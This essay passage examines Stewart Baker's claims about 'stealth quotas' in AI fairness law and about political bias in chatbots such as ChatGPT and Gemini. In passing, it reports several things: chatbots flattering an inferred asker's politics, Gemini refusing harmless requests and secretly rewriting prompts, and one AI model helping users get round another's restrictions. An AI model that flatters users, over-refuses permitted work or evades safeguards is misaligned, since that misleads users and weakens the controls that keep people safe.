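Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, saw much greater legal risk. They concluded that courts would probably treat the leading fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", which the Constitution restricts when a government uses it. Their main precedent was *Gratz v. Bollinger*, where the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. Setting a lower credit score cut-off for one race works similarly. Ho and Xiang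 regretted this conclusion because they wanted to make biased algorithms fairer, but their analysis supports Baker's view that many corrections are racial preferences. It also makes his prediction less likely to come true, because using preferences that courts would strike down is a poor way to avoid lawsuits.

The same article shows that Baker was wrong to assume that fairness must reduce accuracy. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts job performance partly from the number of elective computer science courses a candidate took. The number is a good guide for most candidates but nearly useless for minority candidates, who took fewer because they felt alienated by the curriculum. A model that ignores race will reject many of the best minority programmers. One that considers race can give the courses less weight for those candidates, which makes it both fairer and more accurate.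 Some models can therefore improve in both respects, while others can become fairer only by becoming less accurate. Neither article measures how common each kind is.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

The ADPPA never reached the House floor, but many of its provisions returned in the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The Republican who chaired the House commerce committee and the Democrat who chaired its Senate counterpart released a draft on 7 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). In his May article, Baker attacked this draft. He wrote that its new definition of an algorithm was so broad that it included a spreadsheet, and that companies would have no business necessity defence. The text of the U.S. Congress' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) supports both claims.

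His examples were less reliable. He wrote that if a pool ranked lifeguard applicants by a swimming test and minorities did poorly, the pool would have to adjust their scores until they matched everyone else's. But the bill did not cover information an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring. Harvard was a better example, because the bill covered nonprofits and admissions data. Baker again thought the exemptions for self-testing and diversity would protect the university from Asian applicants' lawsuits, but they exempted it only from the bill's own ban.

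A House subcommittee took up a revised draft on 23 May. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, Baker reported that the disparate-impact language was gone. He said publicity had forced the drafters to retreat, though he acknowledged that nobody had explained the change. He still objected that companies would have to assess and mitigate harm to a "group of individuals", which regulators could interpret as a demand for proportional shares.

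To rule that out, he proposed an amendment that would have forbidden anyone to train or modify an algorithm using race, sex or another protected trait in order to affect its results. The only exception was for remedying proven discrimination that had directly affected the data, and then only if the people who lost out were identified, notified and able to challenge the change. Ho and Xiang had similarly concluded that governments could best defend racial adjustments as a remedy for their own past discrimination.

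The ban was very broad. It would apparently have covered Northpointe's separate risk test for women and the model that discounts computer science courses for minority candidates, even though both are meant to predict more accurately. It might also have stopped the call centre from adopting program B, if a court decided that choosing a program for its smaller disparity amounted to engineering it by race.

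A third draft of the House privacy bill, which Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* dates to 20 June, dropped the sections on civil rights and algorithms. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* reported that 55 organisations asked the committee to restore them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged its supporters to oppose the bill. Joe Jones, research director of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, thought the deletion probably resulted from "horse trading" in Congress.

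On 27 June the committee cancelled its session on the bill four minutes before it was due to start. A press release from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), presented the cancellation as a response to the protests, but Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributes it to Republican opposition to letting individuals sue. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Jones had predicted that the deleted protections would reappear in other legislation. Similar protections appeared in December 2025 in a House bill, which AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) summarises as preventing discrimination and disparate impacts.

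### The executive orders and Colorado

By then the federal government had turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Like Baker, the administration argued that fear of liability pushes employers towards racial balancing, a concern that Heriot and several Supreme Court justices had raised before Baker did. Civil-rights groups answered that the doctrine catches discrimination that nobody will admit to. The order could not remove the doctrine from employment law because Congress had written it into the statute, so workers can still sue.

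A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It criticised Colorado's law in particular, on the ground that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. Civil-rights groups objected that the order would take away state protections when Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

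Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Baker called Colorado the first state to impose stealth quotas. He thought the word "unlawful" probably did not limit the ban to deliberate discrimination. But the word can also apply to "impact", and then a disparity that an employer can justify would not count as algorithmic discrimination.

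The law never took effect. Elon Musk sued, the Justice Department intervened and a federal court issued an injunction, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. On 14 May 2026, two weeks after Baker's death, the governor signed a replacement that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will no longer have to do annual impact assessments, but they must disclose their use of automated systems in important decisions and keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

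Colorado has ended up closer to Weaver's remedy than to the one Baker feared. Weaver had recommended consumer credit as a model in 2021. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new consumer rights, which include explanations of AI-assisted decisions, to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Baker had predicted that companies would pass the burden of removing bias to their vendors, who would build in quotas to be safe. The new law stops developers and users of AI from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, so a company that buys such a tool will still have to answer for its own part in the decisions.

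## ChatGPT and Google Gemini: are chatbots politically biased?

Baker's quota argument was about software that sorts people, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he applied the same suspicion to chatbots. In episode 450 of The Cyberlaw Podcast (28 March 2023), he and Jim Dempsey debated what Baker called the press's "wacky and unjustified fascination" with catching AI in "wrong think". Baker thought such stories served to justify imposing left-wing values on AI's output, which he said already scored "left/libertarian on 14 of 15 standard tests". His notes do not include Dempsey's side.

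The figure comes from *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), published that month by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, asked the 9 January version of ChatGPT every question from 15 online political quizzes. He then entered its answers on the quiz sites and recorded the results. Fourteen quizzes placed ChatGPT on the left, and one, the Nolan Test, rated it moderate. Repeating the quizzes gave similar results.

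Baker had the number right, but "standard" is too generous a description of the tests. Two of the 15 are the English and Spanish versions of one quiz, from a website that also has a quiz matching visitors to Greek gods. "Libertarian" is also questionable, since only two of the verdicts use the word.

The larger problem is that the quizzes can't show why ChatGPT's answers lean left, or whether anyone imposed that lean. Rozado listed several possible causes. ChatGPT had learned from text written largely by journalists and academics, who lean left. The people OpenAI hired to rate its answers may have had biases or received biased instructions. The designers may also have built in a slant, intentionally or not.

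Another of Rozado's experiments fits Baker's charge more closely. He combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group he tested, then ran them through the filter OpenAI used to detect hateful text. The filter was more likely to flag an insult when it was aimed at women rather than men, or at liberals rather than conservatives. OpenAI built the filter to enforce its own policy, so it can less easily blame the training data for these results. But the filter also gave little protection to poor or elderly people, which would be odd if OpenAI had deliberately given it a left-wing bias.

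### What a forced answer measures

The problem with Rozado's method is that it scores only the answers chatbots give when they are made to take a side. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, one of the 15 tests Rozado used. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four permitted answers, none of them neutral. Rozado had added "please choose one of the following" to his prompts. Without an instruction of that kind, three of the four OpenAI models in the 2024 study never picked an option, and the fourth picked one once. In a sample of replies that could not be scored, drawn from all ten models in the study, 63% argued both sides.

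The score also depends on trivial differences in wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its position on the chart moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When they asked for a blog post or similar text, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions. Two-thirds of its changes on economic questions went from left to right.

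Yet GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording of the multiple-choice question, so the objection casts more doubt on its exact score than on the direction of its lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight newer open models. Its 300 test set-ups varied the language, instructions and answer format. Each of these shifted the results considerably, but most models still leaned left and libertarian on average.

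A chatbot's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

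Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat the default asker as a left-leaning academic. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when nobody had mentioned politics. The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for the Republican, which the researchers read as a sign of accommodation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there were only six models, and if the Republican cue brings them all to roughly the same position, those that started furthest left have to move the most. But the main result is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that argues one fixed position to everyone. A conservative who mentions his politics may get a conservative answer, which is flattery and has its own dangers.

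### Ordinary questions and requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for political bias with realistic writing requests, which are more common than political quizzes. It combines 3,916 templates drawn from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively. Another model classified the stance of each reply. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against rather than balanced. Taking a side is sometimes appropriate, for example in an essay on domestic violence. On 20 issues where the researchers compared the models' stances with US voters' opinions, all eight models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

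Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked people to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, as Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The study collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, and people preferred the resulting answers.

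Perception is an imperfect measure, because a true statement can sound partisan, as Hall acknowledged. The researchers also told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they had assessed how users perceive the models, not the motives of AI companies, which were the subject of Baker's theory.

The Washington Post reused their questions in June 2026 with newer models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that a journalist read each answer and marked whether it made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

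The Post limited each answer to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that its customers do not use Claude that way. Gemini usually included opposing views within the same limit, though 30 words does leave little room for them. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, although the Post had asked each question five more times and got fairly stable results.

### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI had published a far more favorable measurement eight months earlier. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than OpenAI's earlier models. Angry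 liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and computer code, so a chatbot could be one-sided in a large share of its political answers and still stay below 0.01% if people rarely asked about politics. The estimate measures how often users encounter bias across all responses, so it doesn't contradict the Post.

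Anthropic tests something else. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), the company describes sending each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. This catches a chatbot that writes three good paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, but a chatbot can pass and still give a left-leaning answer when nobody tells it which side to argue. Of the four companies that both tests covered, Google came out best and OpenAI worst each time, but the gap between them was far wider in the Post's test:

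| Company | Even-handed on paired requests (Anthropic, 2025) | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | under 10% |
| xAI | 96% | more common than only right-leaning ones |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

The Post tested later models than Anthropic did. Anthropic used its own Claude as the grader, though grading with GPT-5 instead gave broadly similar results. The 43% figure for Claude comes from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

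xAI is the awkward case for Baker. Elon Musk promotes its chatbot, Grok, as an antidote to "woke" AI, and it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Neither company can have wanted that. The likeliest explanation is that a left lean comes with the text that all these models learn from, or with the outputs of other chatbots, and persists unless somebody works to remove it.

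A developer can deliberately give a chatbot a political lean. Rozado retrained an OpenAI model on 578 right-leaning answers, plus rephrased copies of the questions, for less than $300 in computing costs, and the model then gave consistently right-leaning answers. Gemini's record suggests that a company can also train for balance. A lab whose chatbot still leans heavily to one side in 2026 may not have chosen that lean, but it has had several years to address it.

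### Invented judges and older white men

Baker was complaining about AI-generated images before Gemini. On 14 November 2023, he and Adam Hickey disagreed about how seriously to take press claims that AI generates biased images. Reporters had mostly complained that image generators drew people in prestigious jobs as white men. Baker complained that an AI did the reverse and kept filling the European Court of Justice with black and female judges who did not exist. His notes do not include Hickey's reasons or the generator's name.

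Both complaints can be fair. A request for "a judge" has no single correct answer, and an image generator that always draws a white man exaggerates the real imbalance. Correcting for this improves those pictures, but it makes a picture of the European Court of Justice inaccurate, because that court has known members and women were a minority of them in 2023.

Four weeks later Baker discussed a paper from Anthropic. He said it showed that AI discrimination by race, gender and age was real, but that an instruction to "really, really, really" avoid it reduced it dramatically. He added that the paper had buried the direction of the bias, which "disfavored older white men" both before the instruction and in whatever bias remained after it.

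For the paper, Alex Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 2 for yes-or-no answers in 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, gender and race. Their score is the change in the log-odds of a yes compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0.5 would raise an even chance to about 62%. Women and non-white people generally scored above the white man, and people older than 60 scored below him. Baker was therefore right about the direction of the original bias. His complaint that the paper buried this finding is half fair, because the abstract mentions only "positive and negative discrimination" but the main results show clearly who gained.

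Baker's word "severe" is somewhat too strong. The effects were generally smaller when only a name hinted at race and gender, as on many real applications, and Anthropic did not permit customers to automate the high-risk decisions in the study. Instructions such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it must ignore demographic details, removed most of the gap. These instructions applied Baker's own standard of individual fairness and did not require a quota. The paper also shows that a model can be biased in favour of women and minorities even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

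### Gemini and the founding fathers

In February 2024 Google let Gemini generate pictures of people, and within three weeks users were posting absurd results. Asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini produced a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. It also varied the race and sex of America's founding fathers, popes and Vikings. It refused some users' requests for pictures of white people.

The probable mechanism is prompt rewriting, in which software changes a user's request before the image model sees it:

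1. The user types a short request, such as "a founding father".
2. A language model expands it, because image models work better from detailed descriptions.
3. Standing instructions tell that language model to vary the ethnicity and sex of any people, so it adds a word such as "indigenous".
4. The image model draws what the expanded text describes, and the user sees the picture but not the text.

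Each step works as designed. The problem is that the instruction in step 3 has no exception for requests that already establish what the people looked like, even without mentioning race, such as "German soldier, 1943."

Google paused Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February and explained why the next day. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world may not want just one type when they ask for a football player or somebody walking a dog. He said the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan did not describe the rewriting of prompts, which users had inferred by getting Gemini to reveal the expanded versions. Google began restoring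 pictures of people in late August 2024 with a new image model, at first for paying customers.

Baker discussed the affair in episode 493. In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley* (Baker, 2024), dated 27 February, he wrote that Gemini's "diversity quotas" were "entirely deliberate efforts by Google" to give users what Google thought they should want. He also accused the company of "sneakily editing prompts".

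Google has said that the diversity was deliberate. It has not said that it intended the Black Nazi soldiers, and it is hard to see why any company would want them, especially one trying to promote diversity. Baker half conceded this when he accused Google of "a unique combination of hubris and incompetence", because incompetence implies that Google did not plan the result. "Quota" fits this case better than most of his examples, since the instruction pushed for a demographic mix regardless of the base rate. Unlike quotas in hiring or university admissions, however, the images did not deprive anyone of a job or a place.

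His word "sneakily" still fits after Google's explanation. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that its image generator DALL·E 2 would show more varied people when a request didn't specify race or sex. Google could have made a similar announcement or displayed the expanded prompt beside the picture. A user who saw the word "indigenous" in a request for George Washington's colleagues would have known at once what had gone wrong and could have deleted the word.

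The episode led Dempsey and Mark MacCarthy to ask more broadly whether anyone can trust AI developers who say they have installed guardrails to make their systems safe. Baker's notes record no defence of Google from either of them, though the notes were never a full account of his guests' views. Their question is a good one whatever one thinks about diversity. Google had a guardrail that acted where it should not have and another that refused harmless requests, and the public found both faults before the company fixed them. A filter against weapons advice or faked nudes could fail in the same ways, or fail to act at all, and its failures would be harder to spot than an image of a Viking of the wrong race. In December, Baker had reported that one AI model could help users get round another's restrictions 25 times faster, which he presented as good news for people who hated AI's "ham-handed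 political correctness", but those restrictions include the ones that keep people safe.

### The order on "woke AI"

Seventeen months after the pause, Gemini's pictures became a reason for federal policy. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. This clearly refers to Gemini, though the order does not name Google. The order attributes the pictures to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, which is close to Baker's reading.

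The order governs which large language models federal agencies may buy and sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing material such as its test results and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

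Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to collect documents such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies from vendors, which makes compliance largely a matter of paperwork. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the political shift in Washington. The quizzes have the weaknesses of all such tests, but the results show no sign of the sharp shift to the right that some Democrats feared.

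In *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the order is probably a use of the government's power as a buyer that the First Amendment allows. He finds its principles reasonable "if imperfectly articulated", and describes its mixture of political rhetoric and technical policy as what it takes to make rational policy under an irrational regime. An order telling companies what their chatbots may say to the public would be much harder to defend.

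The ban on encoding judgments depends on intent, which none of the tests of political slant can measure. OpenAI's model could give left-leaning answers to four questions out of five and arguably still comply, if the lean came from the training text and nobody at OpenAI had put it there. Gemini's rewritten prompts would have been easier to identify as a violation, because the instruction to diversify was intentional and the user could not see it.
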